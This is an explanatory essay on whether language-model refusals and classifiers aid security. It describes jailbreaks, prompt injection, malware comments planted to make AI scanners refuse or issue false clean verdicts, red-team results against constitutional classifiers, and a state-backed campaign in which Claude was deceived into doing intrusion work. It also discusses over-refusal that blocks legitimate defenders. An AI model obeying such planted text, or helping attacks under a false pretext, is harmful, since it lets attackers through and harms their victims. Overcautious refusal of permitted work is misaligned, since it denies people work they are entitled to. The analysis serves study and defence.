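# Do Refusals and Content Restrictions in Language Models Improve Security or Give Attackers a Way In?

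## How language models refuse, and how this became a security question

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Companies sell access to these models as general assistants, and an assistant that can repair a program can also help somebody break into one. Developers therefore make their models decline some requests. A *refusal* occurs when a model declines to answer or to continue, either because of its training or because a filter stopped it. *Content restriction* is the broader term for any rule that stops a model from producing certain output. The reasons for these rules vary. Most of the debate is about weapons and hacking, but Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for programmers who build on its Claude models, also lists help with developing competing AI models as a restricted category, which Anthropic limits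 under its commercial terms.

Developers present refusals as a security measure, meant to deny help to anyone who wants to write malware or culture a pathogen. Some security researchers doubt that this is the only effect, because attackers can provoke refusals on purpose and models also refuse requests from people whose job is to stop attackers.

### The layers that can stop an answer

Developers train refusal into the model itself. After a model has learned from a large body of text, its developer trains it further on sample conversations and on ratings of its answers. The samples include harmful requests for which the good answer is a refusal. This training gives the model a tendency to refuse, but no list of forbidden subjects that anyone could read or correct, and the phrasing of a request can change whether the model refuses it. A *jailbreak* exploits this by wording or arranging input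 so that a model answers what it should refuse.

A *classifier* is a separate model that reads prompts or answers and blocks those it identifies as forbidden. Two of Anthropic's products illustrate this separation. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the two models have the same specifications and price, but only Fable 5 has the safety classifiers. Anthropic restricts who may use Mythos 5.

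A classifier can step in before the model starts writing or partway through an answer, and Anthropic tells programmers to discard any partial answer. The refusal reaches the customer's software as a successful response with a label on it, so software that checks only for errors will miss it. Trained refusals used to look different. Anthropic's documentation for the Claude 4 models listed them as plain text in which the model wrote that it would not help. Under the newer scheme in Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*, both kinds of refusal carry the same label, and another field names the classifier if one acted.

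The crudest layer is a fixed word filter, a program that compares the text with a list of words or phrases and stops on a match. It takes very little computation and behaves the same way every time, so anyone with some patience can find out what is on the list and write around it. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against such lists in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025, even for the narrower job of catching instructions that an attacker has planted in a document, because those instructions can be rephrased in endless ways.

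A provider can soften a refusal by passing a request flagged by a classifier to a less capable model, which answers instead. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes how a request for exploit code or a penetration test (a rehearsed break-in) may be passed from Opus 5 or Opus 5.5 to the older Opus 4.8, while no other model answers an attempt to extract the model's internal reasoning. The user sees a notice, and the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. Switching back may trigger the same classifier again if the flagged request is still in the conversation.

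Account bans act on the person instead of the request. A provider closes the account of someone who keeps asking for forbidden things, but only after the requests have been made, and that person can still try another provider. Anthropic is also adding "account trust signals" to its safeguards, which would presumably let a model answer a question from one customer and refuse the same question from another. A *verified access programme* gives vetted users a model with fewer restrictions. Anthropic runs one for defensive security work and one for the life sciences.

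An *open-weight model* is one whose parameters anyone can download, run privately and alter. Trained refusal is the only layer included in the download, because the others run on the provider's computers. Further training can weaken that refusal.

### The question and the file arrive together

David C gives the example of a recruiter's tool. The developer's instruction asks the model to score whether a CV meets the requirements, and the program pastes the candidate's CV in behind it. The model then receives something like this:

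> Score whether this CV meets our requirements. Jane Smith, accountant, ten years' experience, fluent French …

Only the full stop after "requirements" separates the recruiter's words from the candidate's, and it is text like any other. A database engine handles commands and data separately, which is why programmers can stop a hostile entry in a web form from running as a command. A language model processes all the text together and predicts what comes next. If the candidate has hidden a sentence in the CV that tells the model to approve it, the model may act on that sentence as it would on the recruiter's instruction. This is *prompt injection*, text placed in material a model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. Developers can make it less likely to succeed by putting tags around the CV and by training the model to give instructions priority over anything in the data that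 resembles one. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever prevent prompt injection completely.

Suppose the file is a piece of malware instead of a CV, and the attacker has hidden in it a passage on a subject that models refuse to discuss. When a security analyst asks a model what the file does, the passage causes the model, or a classifier that monitors it, to stop the analysis. This is a *refusal-triggering attack*, in which someone plants text that makes a model refuse so that another person's task fails. Anthropic tells users that its classifiers review everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so content the user never typed can trigger a fallback.

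Unlike ordinary prompt injection, this attack works without the model obeying the planted request. The journalist Bruno Ferreira explained in Tom's Hardware's *New malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* that the attacker wants the scanning bot to refuse the request. Training a model to ignore commands inside files therefore gives no obvious protection when a separate classifier reads the same text and reacts to its subject.

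The natural target is an *LLM-based scanner*, a security tool that gives files or code to a language model and acts on its verdict. If the model refuses, it returns no verdict, and what happens next depends on whether and how the tool's builder planned for that case. A tool that *fails open* lets the item through when the check breaks, while one that *fails closed* holds it back. Failing closed is often safer, but it lets anyone who can insert refusal-triggering text into harmless files halt the queue.

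### Two ways of being wrong

A restriction errs when the model refuses a legitimate request (a *false positive*) or answers a harmful one (a *false negative*).

| | The model answers | The model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful request** | False negative | Correct refusal |
| **Legitimate request** | Correct answer | False positive |

Making a given filter stricter moves cases from the left column to the right in both rows, so harmful answers become rarer and wrongful refusals more common. To reduce both, a developer needs a filter that better distinguishes harmful requests from legitimate ones, but in security work the two overlap. A *dual-use request* is one whose answer helps both attackers and defenders. For example, a list of a program's weak points can be used to repair them or to exploit them.

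Anthropic charges for some refusals that arrive before any output, to make mass probing of its safeguards expensive, but only in categories where it measures few false positives. It charges for such refusals in biology but not in cybersecurity, which suggests that the cyber classifier stops honest customers more often.

A refusal-triggering attack causes a false positive. The analyst's question is legitimate, but the classifier correctly detects a forbidden subject and cannot determine that someone other than the analyst raised it. If the scanner fails open, the wrongful refusal also lets malware through unexamined.

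### What each side is trying to protect

Security engineers sort attacks by which of three properties they damage. Confidentiality means only the right people can read the data. Integrity means nobody has altered the data or the system without permission. Availability means the system works when its legitimate users need it, and an attack on availability is called a *denial of service*.

Developers restrict their models to protect other people's systems. A model that writes working malware may help a user steal a company's files, falsify its accounts or shut down its network, so misuse can damage confidentiality, integrity or availability even when the model itself is working normally.

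Critics who warn of triggered refusals treat the model as another system that needs protecting. They fear mainly a loss of availability, in which an analyst's tool stops working when it is needed. This would be only a nuisance if the file were a CV, but if it is malware, a few seconds without an answer can hide an attack that later steals someone's passwords. The loss of availability then leads to a loss of confidentiality. Developers and critics will misjudge the effect of refusals on security unless they count both the malware a model declined to write and the scans that failed.

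### June 2026

Malware authors had tried to influence AI scanners before. In June 2025, researchers at the security company Check Point found a half-finished sample, named Skynet by its author, with a planted instruction to report that the code contained no malware. This was an attack on integrity, meant to produce a false verdict. It fooled neither of the two OpenAI models Check Point tried it on, o3 and GPT-4.1, according to SC Media's *Prompt injection in malware sample targets AI code analysis tools*.

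A year later, an attacker tried to keep a model from giving any verdict at all. The security firm Socket found malicious packages, part of a credential-stealing campaign known as Hades, that had a long comment containing fake instructions and text about weapons before the working code. John Scott-Railton, a senior researcher at Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates spyware, called forbidden text planted in malware an example of the risk in focusing only on the direct effects of safety training. Teaching a model to refuse questions about weapons has the indirect effect of showing attackers a subject that may make it stop.

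Scott-Railton had earlier worried about the opposite error, models that help when they should refuse. Commenting on an AI-driven hacking campaign that Anthropic linked to China, he was quoted in the Washington Times as saying that models must be able to tell the real ethics of a situation from role-play that hackers invent. Both remarks concern the same ability to judge what is going on behind the words, which a filter based on subject matter lacks.

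The cryptographer and security writer Bruce Schneier brought the case to a wider readership on 18 June. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) contains one sentence of his own, about the developer's aim, and otherwise quotes a technical analysis of the malware. The analysis is more cautious than the headlines that followed. According to it, the danger lies in weak pipelines that feed the beginning of a file to a language model without marking it as untrusted, where the likely results are refusals, confusion or a premature verdict. It adds that pattern matching and behavioural checks still catch the malware, and that the trick is "not a magical bypass". There was also little testing. Tom's Hardware cited only one user of the social network X, who had given the file to Fable 5 and seen the chat pause, and the article itself called this trial "by no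 means scientific".

Other restrictions also drew complaints in the same weeks. On 12 June, Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from public access after the US Commerce Department ordered it to block foreign nationals from using them. When the government lifted the restrictions, Katie Moussouris, a specialist in disclosing software flaws, was only partly pleased. In a post reprinted in Risky Business' *FatFs bugs enable physical access attacks on a load of devices*, she repeated her warning that "fixing jailbreaks" only slows defenders, and noted that Fable 5 would now fall back to a weaker model for coding and debugging. The software developer Simon Willison described a "huge outcry" over a passage in Anthropic's documentation stating that the company would, without notifying users, limit the model's effectiveness on requests about building frontier models. Anthropic apologised and made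 the switch visible, though Willison would have liked it to drop this category of restriction entirely.

By the end of August, the planted text had appeared in a state-backed attack. The security company ESET found a decoy weapons request in a script that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, had used against a target in Ukraine. ESET's researchers treated the find mainly as a lesson for people who build scanners, and insisted in *GuardBreaker* that a lack of output must also trigger further checks.

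The people in these disputes hold five positions. Developers such as Anthropic maintain that restrictions make attacks harder by denying attackers help. Scott-Railton argues that attackers can trigger the same restrictions on purpose. Moussouris and others who work in defence object that refusals slow down the people who find and fix flaws. Critics of political and undisclosed restrictions argue that a model's output is less safe to rely on when it is restricted for reasons its users cannot see. Juraj Janosik, ESET's head of AI, interviewed for Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (2026), blames anyone who builds a defence on a model alone, without other layers of detection.

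The disagreement is partly about which losses matter more, but much of it depends on three questions of fact. The first is how often planted text makes a model refuse, outside a single user's trial. The second is whether attackers refused by one model simply move to another. Tom Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, thinks models that anyone can download have already settled this. The third is whether a developer can make a restriction narrow enough to stop attackers without also blocking defenders.

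## The case that restrictions make attacks harder

Developers argue that refusals make attacks harder, but they do not claim that refusals stop every attacker. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that began evaluating advanced models in November 2023, reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that its testers have found a way past the safeguards of every system they examined. AISI's measurements also partly support the developers' case. Developers say that refusals deny help to people who could not manage an attack alone and take up capable attackers' time, and that people who keep asking for forbidden things draw attention. They add that where the worst outcome is an epidemic, even an imperfect barrier justifies many wrong refusals.

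### Attackers who need the help

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, a paper from Anthropic, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe what a model would have to provide to enable a novice to make a chemical or biological weapon. Its answers would have to be reliable, because a novice cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one. It would also have to help with nearly every step, in enough detail to act on. A safeguard can therefore fail occasionally and still protect people, since one leaked answer leaves the novice stuck at the next step. A *universal jailbreak*, a method that works on the great majority of questions in a field, would defeat the safeguard because the attacker would in effect have a model without one.

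Sharma and colleagues illustrate the point with a process of many steps. They give the attacker a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step, the rate their most successful tester reached, and otherwise only partial information. If partial information were useless and the steps were independent, the chance of getting through ten of them would be 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%. They wisely offer the model as an illustration rather than an estimate, because assuming independence overstates the protection. A real attacker can rephrase a question that failed or look up the missing step in a textbook.

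There is good evidence that models give hackers skills they lack. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) described a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic matched the activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack techniques. The least skilled people used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, so the number of techniques is no longer a good guide to who is behind an attack. Of the 832, 560 (67.3%) used AI to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware, and 54 used it to move around inside a network they had already entered. Anthropic rated 33% of the actors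 as medium risk or higher in the first six months and 56% in the second.

These numbers are a reason to think withholding help could matter, but they describe people whom refusals did not stop. Anthropic chose the 832 from a larger number of bans because it had enough detail on them, and it scored the risk itself. The argument is about people who give up after the first refusal, and they would probably never appear in such a dataset.

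The September 2026 edition of Anthropic's threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes two operations in which Claude refused harmful requests. In the first, an Iranian operator used free accounts to build surveillance malware aimed at people inside Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten direct, openly malicious requests. It was less consistent when the operator split the work into small tasks that each looked like ordinary web development, and the operator obtained a program that recorded keystrokes and took screenshots. In the second, a Russian-run propaganda operation in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator continued the propaganda with anonymous sources but without these accusations, which were its most dangerous element.

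### What the classifiers block

Training a model to refuse does little on its own against a determined questioner, at least in Anthropic's tests. Sharma and colleagues ran a sample of prompts from a *red-teaming* exercise, in which people attack a system with its owner's permission, against several versions of Claude. A version without safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of the prompts, and safety training lowered this only to about 14%. Adding a classifier on the incoming prompts cut the rate to 2%, and adding a second on the answers cut it to 0.5%. The starting rate was probably so low because many testers had already changed the meaning of their questions to get past the safeguards.

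The classifiers are named after a "constitution", a set of written rules about permitted and forbidden content. The rules permit explaining high-school chemistry, for instance, but forbid purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes sample questions and answers of both kinds. Other programs translate and paraphrase the samples or wrap them in known jailbreaks, and the classifiers learn from the results. To cover a new danger, the developer rewrites the rules and generates new samples.

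Anthropic tested a prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for security testers. It invited 405 people, about 183 of whom took part actively, and offered up to $15,000 for a single method that got the model to answer all ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. None of their 113 reports contained all ten answers with even half the detail an unrestricted model gave, though nine contained more than six answers at that level. One submission looked like a complete success until Anthropic traced it to a software fault that let a little text through after the classifier had triggered.

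The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, too much for a usable product. Sharma and colleagues then trained a milder version against chemical weapons only and tested it on 5,681 machine-assembled jailbreak attempts of kinds not included in its training. The guarded model blocked 95%, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points across 5,000 real conversations, with a larger increase for chemistry questions, and running the model took 23.7% more compute. The thousands of hours of human attack tested the prototype, so that result and the milder version's tolerable refusal rate should not be cited as one system's record.

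A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* two weaknesses in the older design, which checked questions and answers separately. Attackers could scatter a request through a long, harmless text, or have the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the question. The new classifier reads the answer together with the question. This takes more compute, so Anthropic first screens exchanges with a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of numbers the model already computes as it writes, which requires almost no extra compute. When the probe's score passes a threshold, which happened for about 5.5% of traffic, a full classifier also examines the exchange. The final score is then 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

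Cunningham and colleagues recorded a serious weakness whenever an attack got a model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Serious weaknesses found | Attack attempts | Real traffic refused | Computing cost (older design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Question and answer read together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
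| Cheap classifier first, full classifier second | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier combined | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last system, and none found a universal jailbreak.

The reduction in computation is the firmest result here. The 40-fold figure in the paper's summary compares the final system with the computation-heavy one in the second row. The reduction is about 29-fold compared with the older design, which is still enough to answer the objection that the system needs too much computation. If the older design still added about 23.7% to computation, as measured in 2025, the new one would add less than 1%.

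The improvement in refusals is smaller than it looks. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the earlier paper's 0.38%, but they measured the older design at 0.073%. The evidence that the newer design is stronger is also weak. At the older design's rate, testers would have found three or four serious weaknesses in 198,000 attempts, and they found one. Experts working outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the system in the third row, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Everyone who wrote the paper works at Anthropic, so the company was judging its own product, although it also had AISI and other outside groups attack various versions.

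A refusal rate of 0.05% is one request in 2,000, including requests that deserved refusal. Most customers would hardly notice it. The wrong refusals presumably fall on the small group of people whose legitimate work is close to a forbidden subject, and an average over all traffic doesn't show how often they are refused. These results also all concern weapons of mass destruction, where few customers have a legitimate reason to ask for the most dangerous details, whereas a great many do in computer security.

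### What it costs a capable attacker

The best outside evidence that safeguards slow attackers down comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which compared two models released six months apart. Its experts needed 40 times as long to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the later model. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as an increase from minutes to several hours, and adds that protection still varies between companies. Because the finding covers only certain models and one category of harm, it does not show that models in general became 40 times harder to misuse.

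Needing several hours of expert work will deter a curious amateur, but a state laboratory can easily spare that time. Only the person who finds the jailbreak has to spend those hours. Anyone who receives it afterwards can use it with almost no effort until the developer notices and closes the gap, so the time AISI measured is a better guide to the difficulty for the first attacker than for later ones. This is one reason developers care so much about how fast they can detect and repair a weakness.

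Jailbreaks take attackers time, and some also make the model less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. It answered 74.2% correctly when asked normally, but 32.3% and 49% when they wrapped the questions in two different kinds of jailbreak. An attacker who gets through may therefore receive advice that is wrong more often than right, and a novice would not know which parts to distrust. The researchers were worried by the gap between the two jailbreak scores, since it suggests that someone could design a jailbreak that harms the model's abilities less.

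Classifiers can also push people towards weaker models. Anthropic describes a researcher in a country it does not serve who was planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block such work, and the researcher used only Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which are in its weakest class. Anthropic judged the help mainly clerical and well below what a stronger model would have given. It does not claim that the researcher meant harm. The case is good evidence that a restriction can reduce the quality of help, though the research continued.

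A weapons team in Yemen met more resistance but still got much of what it wanted. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the team's requests for rocket guidance software, but the team hid the purpose of the work and split it across many sessions. It test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic banned the accounts, but by then the team had built a simulation toolkit that runs without Claude.

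### Refusals as an alarm

Each refusal also leaves a record. An honest customer may trigger a classifier by accident, but someone who repeatedly triggers it with different wordings may be testing its limits. The provider can investigate that account before the person succeeds. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how investigators examine suspicious activity, try to identify who is responsible, ban the accounts and use what they learned to strengthen the safeguards. Anthropic found the 832 banned accounts through automated safeguards and human investigations, then updated its classifiers to detect the highest-risk actors. Anthropic does not report what share of cases began with a refusal.

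In one case from May 2026, a biology classifier blocked every exchange connected with a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to alter a mosquito-borne virus in ways that affect how it spreads and evades the immune system, and planned to do so at a military research institute. Anthropic's investigators looked further and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic offers no service. The platform hid where its traffic came from and used an arrangement under which Anthropic kept no record of the content. Its developer had also built a mechanism that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse.

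Anthropic banned the accounts and informed the authorities and the other affected laboratories. The operator returned within days. Afterwards, the developer tested the software with prompts that Claude normally rejects, and counted the test as a failure if any of them reached Claude. The refusal exposed a network that Anthropic might otherwise have missed, but it also led the network to send its sensitive questions elsewhere. Whether that shift cancels the benefit of detection depends on how good the alternatives are, including the open-weight models that nobody monitors.

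When a refusal serves as an alarm, it identifies an account, and attackers can easily switch accounts. A man in Bangladesh who produced fake political news rotated through 29 of them. A French-speaking hacktivist spent a month using stolen API keys, the passwords that let a customer's software use a model, and mixed the traffic with that of the keys' owners. A refusal in that situation identifies the customer whose keys were stolen.

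Attackers learn from refusals as well. One AI company that wanted to copy Claude's internal reasoning sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting it. Claude rejected the vast majority, but the company kept the techniques that worked and used them in a larger campaign. Anthropic charges for some early refusals, which makes this kind of search more expensive, but a well-funded company can afford it. A high number of refusals also does not prove bad intent, since a virologist or a penetration tester may get many in an ordinary week.

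### GTG-1002

An espionage campaign that Anthropic made public in November 2025 is the strongest case against the argument for refusals. Anthropic attributed it to a group sponsored by the Chinese state, which it calls GTG-1002 (short for "Generative Threat Group"). The law firm Paul, Weiss summarised the company's findings in *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*. The group went after about 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers persuaded Claude that they were a cybersecurity firm carrying out defensive tests, and Claude then did 80 to 90% of the work on its own.

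In its later review, Anthropic wrote that the model in this campaign ran commands, exploited vulnerabilities, stole credentials and made tactical decisions, and needed people only at a few key moments. The attackers used 30 techniques, about as many as some medium-risk actors in the review, but Anthropic scored the campaign 100, the maximum, because the model did so much by itself.

The group got past the refusals by claiming to be security testers, as real testers truthfully do every day. A model that rejected this claim would turn away real testers along with spies. More training against harmful requests does not obviously solve this, because spies and testers may send the same request, and the only difference is then who is asking and whether the network's owner has agreed.

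Anthropic replies that monitoring caught the campaign. According to its *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company noticed suspicious activity in mid-September, and its investigation uncovered the rest. Anthropic then banned the accounts, notified the affected organisations, shared its findings with government agencies and added new classifiers, according to the National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack*. In the full report, Anthropic still describes its safeguards as "generally effective" but concedes that criminals continually look for ways around them.

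This is a convincing defence of monitoring, because nobody would have seen the campaign if the attackers had run the model on their own computers. It is weaker support for refusals, since nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that a refusal led to the detection, which came when the operation was already under way. Supporters could plausibly answer that refusals force attackers to use elaborate pretences and oddly divided tasks, which a monitor can then spot, but the GTG-1002 case does not test this because the pretence worked.

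Anthropic's investigators found no malicious cyber activity on the company's Fable or Mythos models, according to its September 2026 report. Anthropic notes that these models have safeguards that greatly reduce their ability to do harmful cyber work, which may explain the finding. But Fable 5 was new and had been off the market for a time, Anthropic restricts who can use Mythos 5, and the report covers activity only up to August, so attackers had had little opportunity to misuse these models. The older Claude models also still worked well for them.

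### Rare catastrophes

For pathogens, the argument does not require that refusals usually work. Suppose a restriction causes N wrong refusals, each of which costs c, and lowers the probability of a catastrophe by Δp. If the catastrophe would do harm H, the restriction is worth having when

Δp × H > N × c.

Suppose a million wrong refusals cost $10 each, or $10 million in total, and a deliberate epidemic would cost $1 trillion. The restriction breaks even if it lowers the chance of an epidemic by 1 in 100,000. A filter that experts can beat in several hours might well do that, provided some would-be attackers are not experts. This is why developers accept far more wrong refusals in biology than they would for questions about picking locks.

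The weakness of this argument is that nobody has measured Δp. If H is large enough, almost any guess at Δp will justify almost any restriction, including useless ones. A wrong refusal may also cost much more than $10 of annoyance. Refusing someone who is working on a vaccine may slow the response to an epidemic, and that harm should be counted together with the harm from the catastrophe itself.

Anthropic's cases show how hard it is to separate beneficial research from harmful research. A customer of a covert reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application in about an hour, for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The classifiers didn't block the application because it dealt with weakening a virus by removing a gene. But knowing which genes defeat the immune system is equally useful to someone who wants to preserve or strengthen those genes. Two other researchers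 worked on venoms and toxins that could become painkillers or poisons. The biology classifier hardly interfered, because Anthropic had designed it to keep novices from obtaining known weapons.

Anthropic concludes from these cases that a classifier cannot both allow the benefits and prevent the harm when the user's intent is impossible to tell from highly technical work. This conclusion limits its own argument. Anthropic wants filters for the most dangerous content and verified access for the rest. In the meantime, it has launched Fable 5 with restrictions on a wide range of dual-use biology, which it describes as a precaution.

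The catastrophic-harm argument applies poorly to ordinary hacking. Break-ins happen every day, most do limited damage, and many of the relevant questions are useful to both attackers and defenders. Wrongly refusing a request can add directly to the harm the restriction is meant to prevent. To defend a strict cyber filter, a developer needs evidence of how many attacks it stops and cannot rely on the size of the potential harm, H.

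### Whether an answer adds danger

All of this assumes that the withheld answers would have helped. The best test of that assumption in biology, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), did not find a large effect. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either the ordinary internet alone (76 people) or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI (77 people). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory to work on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its known genetic sequence. They received no instructions beyond the goal and safety training. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial gives a fair indication of what such classifiers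 would have kept from novices at the time.

The main measure was whether participants completed all three central tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with models did so (5.2%), as did five without (6.6%), and chance could easily explain the difference (P = 0.759). Models helped most clearly with growing cells, where 68.8% of people with models succeeded compared with 55.3% of those without, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. In the DNA task, the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and people with models had a lower opinion of them at the end of the study than near the beginning.

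Only nine people finished the central tasks, too few for the trial to detect a modest benefit there. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model after the fact. They estimated that access to a language model multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes a value of 1, which would mean no benefit, but a tenfold increase is very unlikely. The participants with language models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. A patient novice with more than eight weeks might have turned that lead into a finished result.

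Mid-2025 models probably gave novices a little help with laboratory work and certainly did not give them a virologist's skills, so strict biology filters on those models prevented less harm than the filters' supporters had feared. Anthropic largely agrees about its older models. It says tests put Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but that it can no longer give the same assurance for its current models. In the June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (its report on the models' safety tests), Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards can significantly help well-resourced attackers, though it judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

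The trial and the system card concern different models and different people, so they do not contradict each other. Novices fail in the laboratory because of problems that a written answer does not fix, such as clumsy pipetting or contaminated cells. A funded laboratory already has skilled staff and equipment, and may lack only the analysis that a strong model can supply. This is a problem for developers because refusals work best against novices, who gained little from the models of 2025. The attackers whom Anthropic now expects to gain the most have the staff and money to spend several hours on a jailbreak.

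## The case that attackers can trigger refusals on purpose

When a model reads files, web pages or messages for a user, an outsider can plant text in them that makes the model refuse, even though the user asked for nothing forbidden. The outsider doesn't need a jailbreak or an account with the AI company. Developers treat a refusal as protection against the person making the request, but that person may not have written the text that triggered it.

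The known cases range from state-backed malware to a prank on Wikipedia. The malware is more alarming, but the evidence that a model stopped is better for the prank.

### From planted text to an unfinished task

An attacker can trigger a refusal through any text that they control and somebody else's model will read, such as a code comment, a support ticket or a web page. The attacker words the text like a forbidden request. When the victim's software passes the text to the model, the model refuses and leaves the victim's task unfinished.

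Code comments are a good place for text meant to trigger a refusal. A comment is a note for human readers that the computer skips when it runs the program, so an attacker can write anything there without breaking the malware. A language model, however, reads the comment along with the code. It reads a comment at the top of the file first, and a long enough one may fill the whole extract that a scanner sends to the model.

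People have planted text meant to trigger refusals for three purposes. Malware authors want a file to pass inspection, so a refusal helps them only if the scanner fails open. Someone who wants to disable a service needs only the refusal, because users can't use an assistant that stops answering. Website owners who want to keep AI systems away from their pages also need only the refusal, and many people would not call this an attack because the owners plant the text on their own sites.

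For malware, the chance of success is a product of four probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

An attacker can get a file past a scanner that uses a language model by including text meant to trigger a refusal. This works if the model reads the text, the model refuses, the scanner treats the refusal as a pass, and no other check catches the file. The probability that the file passes this way is the product of the probabilities of these four events, each given that the earlier ones have happened.

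The trick fails if any of the four probabilities is close to zero. Reports on the 2026 malware show that attackers wrote the text, but contain very little about these probabilities. Estimating the second requires controlled tests.

### Hades

The Hades packages appeared in June 2026 on PyPI, the public library from which programmers download Python code. Hades is a variant of a worm called Mini Shai-Hulud, which steals credentials from programmers' computers and from the servers that build their software. SC Media reported that Socket found 37 malicious files in 19 packages, and another 23 package versions the next day. Some packages were legitimate bioinformatics tools that the attackers had infected. Others had names that differed from those of popular packages by a single typo.

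The stealer was a JavaScript file with the planted comment at the top. According to the analysis that Schneier quoted, the attackers disguised the malicious code below the comment as a long list of character codes, which the script converts back into instructions and runs. In many of the packages, a small start-up file made Python download Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, and launch the stealer whenever anybody started Python.

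According to Tom's Hardware, the comment first claims that the model is running in an unrestricted mode without safety guidelines, then asks for biological and nuclear weapons. This is a common way to begin a jailbreak. The attacker may have included the claim to make a classifier more likely to react, or may have copied an old jailbreak without much thought.

Security companies disagree about what the attacker wanted from the model. Socket's researchers thought the text was probably meant to cause a refusal. StepSecurity (2026) described it as an instruction to ignore the code below, classify the package as verified clean infrastructure and write a favourable security report. Zscaler's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* (2026) follows StepSecurity. It lists a false clean verdict as the failure observed in this file and a safety refusal as another way to get the same result. JFrog's *The malware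 that wants your AI scanner to look away* examines a sample that also opens with text a model should refuse, and argues that the malware's author wanted the model to give no verdict.

Both readings may be right. Socket found fake instructions as well as policy-triggering content, and the attackers may have varied the text between packages. A model that refuses the weapons request will not go on to write the false report, but a scanner that fails open would let the package through after either a refusal or a false report. The weapons request is hard to explain except as an attempt to cause a refusal, because a thief who wants passwords gains nothing from a model that answers it.

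All of this is inference from the comment's text, because nobody has established who wrote it. Zscaler attributes the earlier attacks in this series to a group called TeamPCP with high confidence, but is less certain about those after 12 May. On that day the group published the worm's complete source code and reportedly offered a $1,000 prize for the largest attack built from it, so anyone could have added the comment after that.

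The malware's authors had clearly thought about AI tools. StepSecurity found that the malware searched victims' computers for the settings of 14 AI coding assistants and planted instructions there, so that opening a project with an assistant would launch the malware. Zscaler found that samples from the same month could disguise their traffic as calls to Anthropic's servers. The attackers therefore used planted text to make coding assistants launch the malware and, probably, to make scanners stop analyzing it.

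None of these companies names a scanner that the comment fooled, and at least one company caught some of the packages quickly. Ra reported in *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens* (2026) that attackers uploaded six malicious versions in under 60 seconds and that the security company Endor Labs quarantined all six within 30 minutes. The attackers had used Bun for the uploads, which was a warning sign because Python programmers normally use Python's own packaging tools. Still, malware that runs whenever Python starts can steal a password in much less than 30 minutes. The episode also doesn't show how well scanners built on a language model performed.

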